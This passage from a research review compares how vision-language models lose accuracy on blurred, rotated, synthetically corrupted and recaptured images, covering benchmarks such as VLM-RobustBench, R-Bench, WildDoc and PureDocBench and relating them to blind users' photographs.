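Tests on scientific figures suggest that rotation still lowers newer models' scores. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports that rotating the figures lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6% to 70.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2% to 72.0%, while adding noise changed either score by less than half a point. Scientific figures are full of small labels, so the large loss from rotation fits the results on product photographs. But the figures were originally clean, and the researchers did not try several orientations at once, so these losses can't be applied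 to a photograph of a medicine box.

Sighted people also submit flawed uploads. *SnapBench* (2026), which tests models that search for information using a phone picture and a question, reports that about 71% of 5,000 real uploads to a commercial service had at least one detectable problem in the picture or the text.

The annotated product photographs are public, so anyone can run a newer model on them. Marking the captions is slow, since a person has to check 1,859 of them for each model.

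## Blur and other damage added to clean benchmark images

Software can damage a clean benchmark picture without changing its question or answer. This avoids the main weakness of the product-photograph comparison, where the clear and flawed pictures showed different products. The added damage lowers scores, in the worst cases by more than 30 points. But the loss depends heavily on how much answering a benchmark's questions requires the pictures, and there is little evidence that losses from added damage predict losses on photographs that blind people take.

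### How the method works

The practice of adding damage to clean benchmark images comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of damaged copies of ImageNet photographs. Researchers now call this kind of damage synthetic corruption. The 15 standard kinds include random noise, several blurs, snow, fog and file compression, each at five strengths.

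A test of this kind has three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean pictures and record its accuracy.
2. Apply one kind of damage, at one strength, to every picture.
3. Run the model again with the same questions and settings, and subtract the new accuracy from the old one.

VLM researchers took up the method quickly. *ChEF* (2023) applied several kinds of damage in sequence to each picture. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) tested VQA models on 213,000 altered images. Researchers also use the method to argue for new ways of training, as in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026). The strength of such an argument depends on how closely the computed damage matches the damage in users' pictures.

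### Which kinds of damage cost most

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is one of the broadest tests of current open models. It has 133 settings, made up of 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each and seven on/off changes, such as turning a picture to greyscale. It tests 11 models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3) on a fifth of the questions in MMBench and MMMU-Pro. The table gives average losses for the nine models that answer without reasoning first. Some of the averages were calculated from the published scores for each model or family.

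| Change to the picture | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging sixfold | 30.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Strong elastic distortion (as if printed on stretched rubber) | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Strong zoom blur (as if the camera moved forward) | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild glass blur (as if seen through frosted glass) | 8.1 | 5.5 |
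| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The largest single drop in accuracy was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B on enlarged MMBench pictures. Strong darkening, which makes a picture look nearly black, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. A separate table gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models, but that figure is doubtful. Only about 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong under darkening, and accuracy can't fall by more than that. With either figure, a picture that looks terrible to a person can be easier for these models than one that looks slightly frosted.

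Stronger damage did not always lower scores more. Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' MMBench scores by 7.0 points at the mild setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strong one. A likely reason is that the software makes glass blur by shuffling neighbouring pixels and smoothing the picture, and in this test only the smoothing increased between settings. More smoothing may hide the jagged edges that the shuffling leaves. A hand-held phone doesn't shuffle pixels, so the 8.1-point loss is probably weak evidence about VizWiz. Very strong file compression, which real uploads do undergo, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6.

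Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models understand image content well but are fragile when the spatial layout changes. They suspect this is because of how encoders cut images into patches. Distortion moves the contents of each patch around, while darkening leaves them in place.

Enlargement fits this explanation less well. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its size permanently destroys detail, yet it lowered the Qwen models' scores by only 4.9 points and the InternVL models' by 9.7. Enlarging a picture destroys nothing unless the software then crops the result to the original size. After a sixfold enlargement, that crop would leave one thirty-sixth of the picture. The published settings give only the scale factor, so it is unclear whether this happened. If it did, the largest losses in the test came from missing content, which is closer to bad framing than to blur.

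Some of the changes also alter the correct answer, which is supposed to stay the same. A horizontal flip, which lowered scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, swaps left and right, so the correct answer to a question about what stands to the left of the table changes. When colours are inverted, a model that calls a red car cyan has described the altered picture correctly but is marked wrong. Blur and noise don't cause this problem until they are so strong that nobody could answer the question. The right response is then to decline, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

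A later version of *VLM-RobustBench* has 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and reports the same main losses.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A model can answer some benchmark questions without the picture, by guessing from the wording or from general knowledge. Damage to the picture can't affect those answers. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model a second time with the images removed and defined

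visual gain = accuracy with clean images − accuracy without images

They then expressed each loss as a share of the visual gain:

relative corruption error = (loss of accuracy / visual gain) × 100%

A value of 100% means the model does no better with the damaged image than with no image. The table gives the value for Qwen3-VL-4B under the type of damage that lowered its performance most on each benchmark.

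| Qwen3-VL-4B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean images | 88.4% | 31.5% |
| Accuracy without images | 40.2% | 24.4% |
| Visual gain | 48.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Largest loss | 26.3 points | 7.4 points |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

On MMBench, the worst damage removed about 55% of what the images contribute to scores. The largest drop on MMMU-Pro was less than a third as many points, but it removed the images' entire contribution.

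Saxena and colleagues treat values above 100% as a sign that damage can mislead a model. The evidence for that is weak here, because the difference between 7.4 and 7.1 points amounts to one or two questions.

The visual gain on MMMU-Pro ranged from 7.1 points for Qwen3-VL-4B to 17.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B, compared with 44 to 51 points on MMBench. The smaller gain on MMMU-Pro limits how far image damage can lower scores there. If blur removed 30% of Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain, its score would fall by about 14.5 points on MMBench and about 2.1 on MMMU-Pro.

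A loss of 2 points on MMMU-Pro is hard to tell from chance because the test has only 532 questions. At the strongest settings, an average of 4.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, or about 24 answers lost and 15 gained. If all 39 had changed at random, losses and gains would typically have differed by about 6 questions, or 1.2 points. The measured loss of 1.7 points is barely larger than this noise for a single model and setting. Finding almost no loss on a blurred MMMU-Pro would therefore not show that a model copes with blur.

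The most accuracy that image damage can remove depends on the model as well as the benchmark. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, it scored 35.2% on MMMU-Pro and lost at most 9.0 points to damage. The version that reasons first scored 50.0% and lost up to 23.1 points. It seems to extract more information from the images, so damaging them can lower its score further. The same benchmark may therefore be much more sensitive to image damage when used with the reasoning models of late 2026.

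Researchers disagree about which baseline to subtract from a model's score. *ChEF* subtracted the score expected from random guessing. If every MMBench question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Qwen3-VL-4B's 26.3-point loss would be 41% of its advantage over guessing instead of 55% of its visual gain. The no-image score is the better baseline because it includes what the model can infer from the question alone. But some models can't be tested this way because they don't accept a question without an image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of whether benchmarks need their images, supplies a black image instead.

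Visual gain would be harder to interpret on VizWiz. Without the image, "unanswerable" is a sensible reply to almost every question, so a cautious model would get a high no-image score and a small visual gain even if it used the photographs well. Visual gain would need to be calculated on answerable questions only.

### Whether damage changes the ranking

If damaged benchmarks ranked models in a different order, they would show something that clean scores don't. Saxena and colleagues ranked their models by mean corruption error, a measure from ImageNet-C. For each kind of damage, it divides the model's errors by those of a reference model, then averages the results. Lower is better, and the reference model scores 100%.

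Qwen3-VL-30B had a mean corruption error of 62.9% on MMBench, measured relative to Gemma 3 12B. It also made far fewer errors than Gemma on the clean pictures, 9.3% against 14.7%, a ratio of 63.3%. Its good result on damaged pictures therefore mostly reflects its good result on clean ones. The same is roughly true of the other models, and all nine have a mean corruption error within about 7 points of their clean ratio. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and mean corruption error across the nine models is about 0.85. The main exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which ranked third on clean pictures and sixth on damaged ones.

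The order barely changed because most of the 133 settings did little harm. Multiplying each model's average relative corruption error by its visual gain gives an average loss of only 1.7 to 3.5 points on MMBench. The models differ more on individual kinds of damage. Strong shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1. An average over 133 settings hides such differences and gives inverted colours as much weight as motion blur.

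*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), however, cites an earlier benchmark, MMRobustBench, which applied 14 kinds of damage to seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. The two results are compatible if "robustness" means how much accuracy a model loses on damaged images. A model can lose more than its rivals and still be the most accurate on those images if it started far enough ahead.

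### Pictures that get worse while scores get better

Several studies report that damaging the images sometimes raises a model's score. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested three open models on pictures with digitally added noise, blur, snow and fog. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on pictures with defocus blur, which imitates a lens focused at the wrong distance. ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and MathVista consists of math problems with figures.

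| Model | TextVQA: clean, blurred | ScienceQA: clean, blurred | MathVista: clean, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.2%, 54.1% | 64.9%, 65.2% | 23.3%, 24.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 63.8%, 51.5% | 71.3%, 72.1% | 26.5%, 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.9%, 54.2% | 79.3%, 75.7% | 61.6%, 56.5% |

Averaged over all five kinds of damage, LLaVA-1.5's score on MathVista rose by 1.08 points. Xing and colleagues found that the model's attention to the picture became more concentrated as the damage increased. They suggest that damage may suppress irrelevant detail and help the model focus on what matters.

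A simpler explanation is that the weaker models hardly used the pictures on those tests, so changes of about a point up or down under damage mean little. The strongest of the three, Qwen2.5-VL, did not gain on any test under any kind of damage. On TextVQA, where every model has to read text in the picture, blur lowered all three scores, and the most accurate model lost the most (nearly 24 points). The models had been almost 20 points apart and ended up within 3 points of one another. This fits the suggestion from the product photographs that blur lowers scores mainly where small print matters. It also means that blurring a reading benchmark can hide most of the difference between a good model and a poor one.

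Saxena and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which damaging the images raised Qwen3-VL-4B's MMMU-Pro score in 74.4% of the 133 settings. They interpret this as a sign that the model relies little on the images, and its visual gain of 7.1 points supports this. But the average rise was only about half a point, and all 133 comparisons use the same clean score. If that score happened to be slightly low, most of the damaged versions would look like improvements.

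Image restoration software could in principle undo the damage. Xing and colleagues ran a restoration network on the blurred TextVQA pictures before giving them to Qwen2.5-VL. For motion blur, this raised accuracy from 61.4% to 70.3%, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to the blur. For defocus blur, it made no difference. Restoration can also introduce errors. *Robust-U1* (2026), which trains a model to rebuild the clean picture before answering, includes an example in which a different model, BAGEL, rebuilt the wrong picture. A sharp but wrong reconstruction of a blurred medicine label could be worse than the blur.

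### Answers that change when nothing is wrong with the picture

Part of what looks like sensitivity to damage may be ordinary instability in models' answers. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) made 27 altered versions of each picture, using changes that should not matter. They shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, added or cropped a thin border, shrank pictures to 90%, and tilted them by 30 degrees. They also printed distracting text across some copies.

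On NaturalBench, a set of simple questions that are hard to guess, 7% of the image changes altered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, and 36% of the pictures had at least one altered answer. If the altered answers had been spread at random, about 86% of the pictures would have been affected (1 − 0.93²⁷). So the model's answers are stable on most pictures but change often on a minority. The stable answers were much more likely to be correct.

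Larger commercial models were no steadier under the mildest changes. Shifting the picture sideways changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of those from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini. The printed text changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the pictures, but it included instructions such as "Answer 'No'", so this result mostly reflects whether a model follows instructions it finds in a picture.

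These results suggest that a blur test should have a control. If a two-pixel shift changes some answers, some of the answers that change under mild blur would have changed anyway. Neither *VLM-RobustBench* nor the study by Xing and colleagues subtracts this background rate. The omission affects accuracy less than counts of changed answers, because chance changes from wrong to right partly offset those from right to wrong.

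### Damage made in front of a real camera

Researchers normally use software to damage a picture after it has been taken. For *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also damaged some pictures while taking them. They mounted a camera on a small wheeled robot, took a sharp photograph, and immediately took the same view again with an obstacle in the way, the lights changed or the camera shaking. They used software to add the remaining kinds of damage, such as compression and transmission errors. The benchmark covers 33 kinds of damage and pairs each of its 1,485 clean pictures with one damaged version.

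The team tested 20 models and compared the best, GPT-4o, with five people. The human score leaves out the best and the worst of the five. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Where the damage arises | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the scene (movement, light, obstacles) | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| At the camera (lens blur, shaking, low resolution) | 0.572 | 0.602 |
| In the sensor's electronics | 0.614 | 0.675 |
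| In compressing the file | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| In sending the file | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| In decoding the file | 0.620 | 0.708 |
| In later editing | 0.634 | 0.692 |

Li and colleagues conclude that damage from the scene and the camera harms models far more than the other kinds, probably because training data rarely includes it. GPT-4o scored about 6 points lower on the first two rows than on the rest. But people scored nearly 8 points lower on those rows, so much of the difference may be that these pictures are harder. The robot's pictures also show different scenes from the software-damaged benchmark photographs, and the team did not publish clean scores for each row.

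Grouping the same results by type of damage supports their conclusion better. For poor lighting, obstacles and shaking, GPT-4o scored 0.533 and people scored 0.629, a gap of nearly 10 points and the largest for any type. For blur the gap was under 2 points, which suggests that people and GPT-4o struggled with much the same blurred pictures.

R-Bench also scores whether a model keeps its answer when the picture gets worse. Li and colleagues multiply the correctness of the model's answer to the clean picture by the similarity between its answers to the clean and damaged pictures, so that a model isn't rewarded for giving the same wrong answer both times. On a multiple-choice question, a model scores 1 only if it was right on the clean picture and gave the same answer on the damaged one.

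In a few cases, scores in R-Bench rose as the damage got stronger. The open model ShareGPT4V scored 0.615 on free-answer questions with medium damage and 0.647 with strong damage. Li and colleagues speculate that some damage helps certain models extract information. But every picture appears at only one strength, so the two scores come from different sets of about 165 questions each, and a 3-point gap between sets that small is weak evidence that stronger damage helped. The three strengths may also have been similar, because people scored 0.671, 0.670 and 0.672 on them, even though the team defined strong damage as severe enough to mislead people.

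### Whether computed damage predicts losses on real photographs

The most direct comparison of computed and natural damage comes from a different task, in which models label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models trained on clear pictures from the Cityscapes collection. They tested the models on Cityscapes pictures with computed damage and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow, then calculated how closely the scores on the two kinds of picture rose and fell together.

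| Real condition | Computed damage | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Night | Brightness | 0.270 |
| All conditions | Average of all 15 kinds | 0.759 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average over many kinds of computed damage is a reliable stand-in for real damage when comparing models, but single kinds are much less reliable. Computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did, so a filter's name is a poor guide to what it imitates. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes pictures lighter. A correlation also reflects only the order and relative spacing of the models, so it would be just as high if every model lost 5 points to computed snow and 25 to real snow.

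The available evidence on whether blur added by software resembles real blur compares the pictures, not models' answers to questions about them. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) built a test with 40 kinds of image damage, of which blur was the most harmful family. On a reduced version of the test, blur lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.5% to 53.6%. To check how realistic their motion blur was, they took 4,913 sharp photographs that have counterparts with real blur, blurred the sharp ones by software, and compared the three collections using the Fréchet inception distance. This measure uses a neural network to turn pictures into numbers, then compares the averages and spreads of two collections. Identical collections have a distance of 0.

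The distance was 22.9 between sharp pictures and those with real blur, 26.8 between sharp pictures and those with computed blur, and 15.9 between the two kinds of blur. The team calls this a faithful approximation, though it also says that the gap between computed and real damage remains uncertain. That uncertainty deserves more weight, because computed blur, though closer to real blur than sharp pictures were, was still about 70% as far from it. Similarly, Chiu and colleagues found with VizWiz that quality programs trained mostly on computed damage could not pick out the photographs that people found unrecognisable.

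Computed darkening can differ greatly from real darkness. *VLM-RobustBench* darkened images by multiplying every pixel value by 0.1. A white pixel drops from 255 to about 25 and a mid-grey one to about 13, so the outlines of a label survive, and a model may be able to recover them easily. A phone in a dark kitchen records little light, and its sensor noise can hide the print. This is probably why strong computed darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points, whereas people could not recognise the content of over 40% of the VizWiz photographs labelled too dark.

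Bad framing, the most common flaw in VizWiz, is largely missing from these tests. The closest substitutes cover part of the picture with a block or a grid. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), which separates errors of perception from gaps in knowledge, acknowledges that its own mixture of blur, noise, compression and shrinking leaves out natural problems such as objects that hide the subject. Software can easily crop a picture, but a random crop may remove the part that holds the answer, and then the old reference answer no longer applies. A person would have to check every cropped picture, which would take away the method's main advantage, that it takes almost no work.

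Real flaws also come in combinations, as in most of the flawed product photographs, while most of these tests apply one kind of damage at a time. *ChEF* and *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* combine several, but at strengths chosen by the researchers or at random. In a blind person's photograph, the flaws have common causes. Someone who holds the phone too close to a tin is likely to both blur the picture and cut off the brand name.

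The questions also differ. After software blurs a clean benchmark image, a question such as "Are these trains moving?" still gives the model a clue that the image shows trains. Questions from blind people in VizWiz, such as "What is this?", often contain no such clue. This is another reason that blurred versions of clean benchmarks probably understate how much accuracy models lose on poor photographs.

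More realistic editing can produce larger losses. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, argue that noise, pixelation and computed blur cover only some of the problems that affect a robot's camera images. They edited pictures of scenes to add physically plausible problems such as glare, shadow and clutter, and kept the questions the same. Scores fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the older Qwen3-VL models. InternVL3.5 went from 10.0% to 9.9%, but its score was already too low for this to show robustness. Because these are edited pictures of robot scenes, the 24-point loss for Qwen3.6 can't be used as an estimate for photographs of household packages.

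No published study appears to have measured the same VLMs' losses on computed blur and on natural blur in comparable photographs. Researchers could use software to blur Garg and colleagues' 729 clear product photographs until people rate them as blurred as the 143 photographs whose only flaw is blur, then have the same models caption both sets. If GPT-4.1 lost about 20 points on each, researchers could substitute computed blur for natural blur with some confidence. Until someone runs that comparison, researchers can conclude from a loss on a blurred clean benchmark that a model is sensitive to blur, but not how often it will misread a blind person's photograph.

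## The same documents as clean files and as photographs

Researchers can also degrade a clean image without software by printing it or showing it on a screen and then photographing it. They ask the model the same question about both versions. The correct answer stays the same, as it does with computed blur, but the damage comes from a real camera. These recaptured images are therefore the closest thing so far to a fair test of image quality. On one such test, leading VLMs of 2024 and early 2025 lost 16 to 44 points, while people lost about one. The main studies use documents, probably because a page is much easier to reproduce than a physical object.

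### How WildDoc photographs a clean test

*WildDoc* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) starts from three existing question-answering tests, one each for scanned documents, charts and tables. The scanned-document test is *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), which has 50,000 questions about more than 12,000 document images.

WildDoc printed the documents and photographed each one four times. Each photograph followed a preset combination of surroundings, lighting, camera angle, paper damage (such as creases or bends) and effects such as shadow or blur. Inspectors sent back any photograph that didn't show the whole page or that a person couldn't use to answer the question. The final set has more than 12,000 photographs.

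On an automatic quality scale from 0 to 4, the DocVQA scans averaged 3.40 and the photographs 1.57. But on a sample of 1,000 questions, people answered 97.2% correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the scans. So for the scanned documents at least, very little of the accuracy that models lose on photographs can come from information lost when the documents were photographed.

The scores for scanned documents use edit distance, which is the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If *d* is the edit distance between the model's answer and the correct one, and *L* is the length of the longer of the two,

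credit = 1 − *d*/*L* if *d*/*L* is below 0.5, and otherwise 0

If a page gives a total of 426,370 and the model answers 420,370, one of the seven characters (counting the comma) is wrong, so the answer earns 0.86 even though the amount is off by 6,000. The chart and table tests give no partial credit.

### Large losses for models, small ones for people

The table shows scores on the clean files and on the photographs for five of the 20 models in the study. The last column gives the consistency score, which is the share of questions that a model answered correctly from all four photographs, averaged over the three tests.

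| Model | Scanned documents | Charts | Tables | Right on all four photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 96.9 → 77.3 | 89.1 → 79.5 | 82.6 → 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.5 → 80.3 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 83.2 → 64.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.4 → 81.0 | 81.3 → 30.6 | 80.0 → 67.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 → 63.2 | 86.7 → 30.3 | 75.7 → 54.4 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 → 54.3 | 90.8 → 37.1 | 82.1 → 45.1 | 25.5 |

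GPT-4o lost 28 points on scanned documents, close to the 24 points GPT-4.1 lost on flawed product photographs. The models and the flaws differ, but the similar losses make it less likely that GPT-4.1's loss came mostly from the clear and flawed photographs showing different products.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 66.5% of the chart photographs, but its consistency score, the share of questions it got right on all four photographs, was 45.5%. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the photographs, that score would have been only about 20% (0.665⁴), so it read some pages reliably and others badly. Still, it must have answered at least 28% of the questions correctly from one photograph and incorrectly from another, and for those questions a second picture could have changed the answer.

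Models with similar scores on the scans also differed widely on the photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model InternVL2.5-78B both scored 95.4 on the scans, but 54.3 and 69.5 on the photographs. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.83 across all 20 models, but only about 0.45 among the ten that scored above 90 on the scans. Part of the reason is that those ten models' scan scores are so close that a point or two decides their order, so almost any harder version of the test would have rearranged them.

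Wang and colleagues also broke down the losses of two models by the condition of the photograph.

| Condition | Loss, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Loss, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Bent page | 20.9 points | 34.7 points |
| Wrinkled page | 21.1 | 34.1 |
| Creased page | 19.2 | 33.8 |
| Photographed at an angle | 17.6 | 28.3 |
| Shadow, overexposure, blur and similar effects | 17.5 | 24.8 |
| Photographed from a screen | 8.3 | 9.1 |

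Scores fell most for damaged paper and least for screens. The breakdown has no separate figure for blur, and its categories overlap, since a creased page may also be badly lit. So WildDoc can show how much scores fall when documents are photographed under poor conditions, but not how much of that drop is due to blur.

### Newer models, and repairing the photograph first

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DocIntent*, ran newer models on WildDoc and tested whether repairing the photographs first would help. Image-repair programs can sharpen a photograph, flatten a curved page, remove shadows, even out the lighting, and remove the wavy stripes that appear in photographs of screens. The method uses them selectively:

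1. Ask the model whether it can answer the question from the photograph. If it can, take its answer.
2. If not, ask which flaw gets in the way most, and run the repair program for that flaw.
3. Show the model the picture before and after the repair, and ask whether the relevant text has become easier to read. If it has not, undo the repair and stop using that program.
4. Start again with the current picture.

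| Model | Score as photographed | Score with selective repair | Right on all four, as photographed | Right on all four, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 84.3 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| Doubao-2.0-Pro | 76.5 | 78.4 | 63.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76.1 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.9 | 69.5 | 38.7 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | 57.9 | 31.9 | 43.7 |

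Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the newer models, scored far above the models of 2024 and early 2025, the best of which averaged 73.7. Even without repair, it beat every other model in the table with repair. But newer models do not always read photographs better, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored below Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 70.6.

Repairing the photographs recovered only part of the loss. Huang, Wu and colleagues published clean DocVQA scores for two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. Gemini scored 95.6 on clean scans, 92.8 on photographs and 94.1 on repaired photographs, so repair recovered nearly half of its 2.8-point loss. Qwen3.5-9B scored 95.3, 82.5 and 85.4, so repair recovered less than a quarter of its 12.8-point loss. These shares are approximate because the clean and photographed tests may not contain exactly the same questions.

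Running all five repair programs on every photograph, in a fixed order, lowered Gemini's average over the three tests from 83.0 to 79.5 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 68.5 to 63.5. Repair programs can smear or distort letters that were readable before. When forty graduate students with experience of document restoration chose repairs by hand, knowing the question, they raised the averages only to 84.5 and 72.2, about the same as the automatic method. The quality of the repair programs therefore seems to limit recovery more than the choice between them.

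With the repair method, GPT-5.2 also processed about eight times as many tokens (the small units of text and image that models handle) per question as it did without repair.

### The same pages in three conditions

WildDoc has no pages with damage added by software, so it can't show whether such damage would have given the same result. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which has three versions of each of 1,475 pages. The clean version is an image made directly from the page's source file. The digital version has effects added by software, such as ageing, photocopying marks and uneven light. The real version is usually a phone photograph of a printout, a photocopy or a screen, though some are screenshots compressed by social media. The team generated the pages from scratch, which makes them less likely to have appeared in models' training data.

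The task is document parsing, or transcribing the whole page, including its tables and formulas. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of text accuracy (100 minus the edit distance as a percentage), formula accuracy and table accuracy. The study covers 58 models released up to September 2026, of which 26 are general VLMs and the rest are specialised transcription programs.

Scores fell by an average of 3.3 points on the digital version and 11.6 on the real one, so simulated damage lowered scores less than a third as much as real capture did. The table gives scores and ranks among all 58 models.

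| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Position, clean | Position, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR (specialised) | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 | 1 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 2 | 3 |
| OvisOCR2 (specialised) | 81.5 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 71.7 | 61.6 | 17 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 32 | 5 |

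TeleOCR has the highest score on the clean versions but ranks eighth on the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2 points higher on the real versions than on the clean ones, and the study doesn't explain why.

The rank correlation that is missing for VizWiz can be calculated here from the published scores. Across all 58 models, it is about 0.97 between the clean and digital versions and about 0.90 between the clean and real ones. As with the image classifiers, weak models raise these figures. Among the 20 models with the best clean scores, the correlation between clean and real is about 0.71. Ceiling effects can't explain this lower correlation as easily as they can in WildDoc, because the best clean score is 87 and the average is about 69.

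The digital version was a somewhat better guide to the real version, with a correlation of about 0.82 across the same 20 models. This agrees with the street-scene study, although the digital version greatly understated the size of the loss.

Much of the reordering comes from ranking two kinds of program together. Specialised programs that work in stages lost 14.2 points on the real versions, while general VLMs lost 9.3. The correlation between clean and real results is about 0.89 among the 26 general VLMs, and about 0.72 among the ten with the best clean scores. The clean ranking is therefore a reasonable first guide to how a general VLM will rank on photographs, but a poor way to choose between the leading ones.

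### What flattening the page recovers

The specialised programs that work in stages first divide the page into rectangular blocks and then read each block. On a curled page the lines of text don't fit into rectangles, so a program may cut a line in half or miss it, and the later stages can't recover the missing text. If this is the main problem, flattening the picture should remove most of the loss.

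*DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of 981 documents: the original files, photographs of them, and the same photographs after a commercial service had flattened them. The table shows the error on English pages as edit distance on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | Photographed | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
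| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL (specialised) | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (specialised) | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |

On average, the error rose from clean files to photographs by about 18 points for general VLMs and about 25 points for specialised programs. Flattening the photographs typically removed around 80% of the increase on English pages and around 60% on Chinese ones.

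These figures probably overstate what flattening can do for real photographs. Of the 1,381 "photographed" images, 981 are software simulations and 400 are real photographs of 100 of the documents. A computed curve may be easier for a flattening program to undo than a real crease. According to its listing, the service also enhances the image, so some of the gain may come from better contrast.

Wild-OmniDocBench gives better evidence on the size of the loss. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, recaptured every page of the same source benchmark. They folded, bent or crumpled printouts and photographed them in different light, and also photographed pages on screens. Seven models lost between 6.7 and 19.8 points. The open VLM Qwen3-VL-235B lost 9.5 points overall, but only 3.0 on plain text and 17.9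 on tables, so it still read most of the words but often put them in the wrong row or column. The three programs that work in stages lost 19 to 20 points each. Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *TeleOCR*, report that flattening these photographs substantially improved such programs, which supports the explanation about rectangles.

The gains are modest in DocIntent and large in DocPTBench, probably because the two test different kinds of damage and different kinds of program. Curving or rotating a page, unlike blurring it, leaves the letters intact, so software can correct much of the damage. General VLMs that answer one question also have less to gain because they don't depend on neat rectangles.

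The loss also depends on training. Li, Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model on two equally large sets of pages. One set came from a conventional process for turning PDF files into training data. The other had more varied layouts, and the team altered about a fifth of its pages to look like casual photographs. The second set raised the model's score by 3.8 points on clean pages and 8.2 on photographs. The disagreement about whether VLMs could learn to read blurred labels lacked this kind of experiment. The result suggests that training helps, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the varied layouts from that of the altered pages. The photographs also had more crumpling and bad lighting than blur.

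Newer versions of the specialised programs have also closed much of the gap. PaddleOCR-VL scored 72.2 on the Wild-OmniDocBench photographs in the first study, and version 1.6 scored 87.4 in the tests by Cai and colleagues. The two studies' scores for dots.ocr, which both tested, differ by about 4 points, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

### How close these photographs are to blind people's

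Bad framing is the most common flaw in VizWiz but is almost absent from WildDoc, whose inspectors rejected any photograph that cut off part of the page. The photographers were sighted and followed instructions about angle and light. Their pictures were deliberately poor, but the text that answered the question was always in view, so these tests don't show whether a model declines to answer when that text is out of view.

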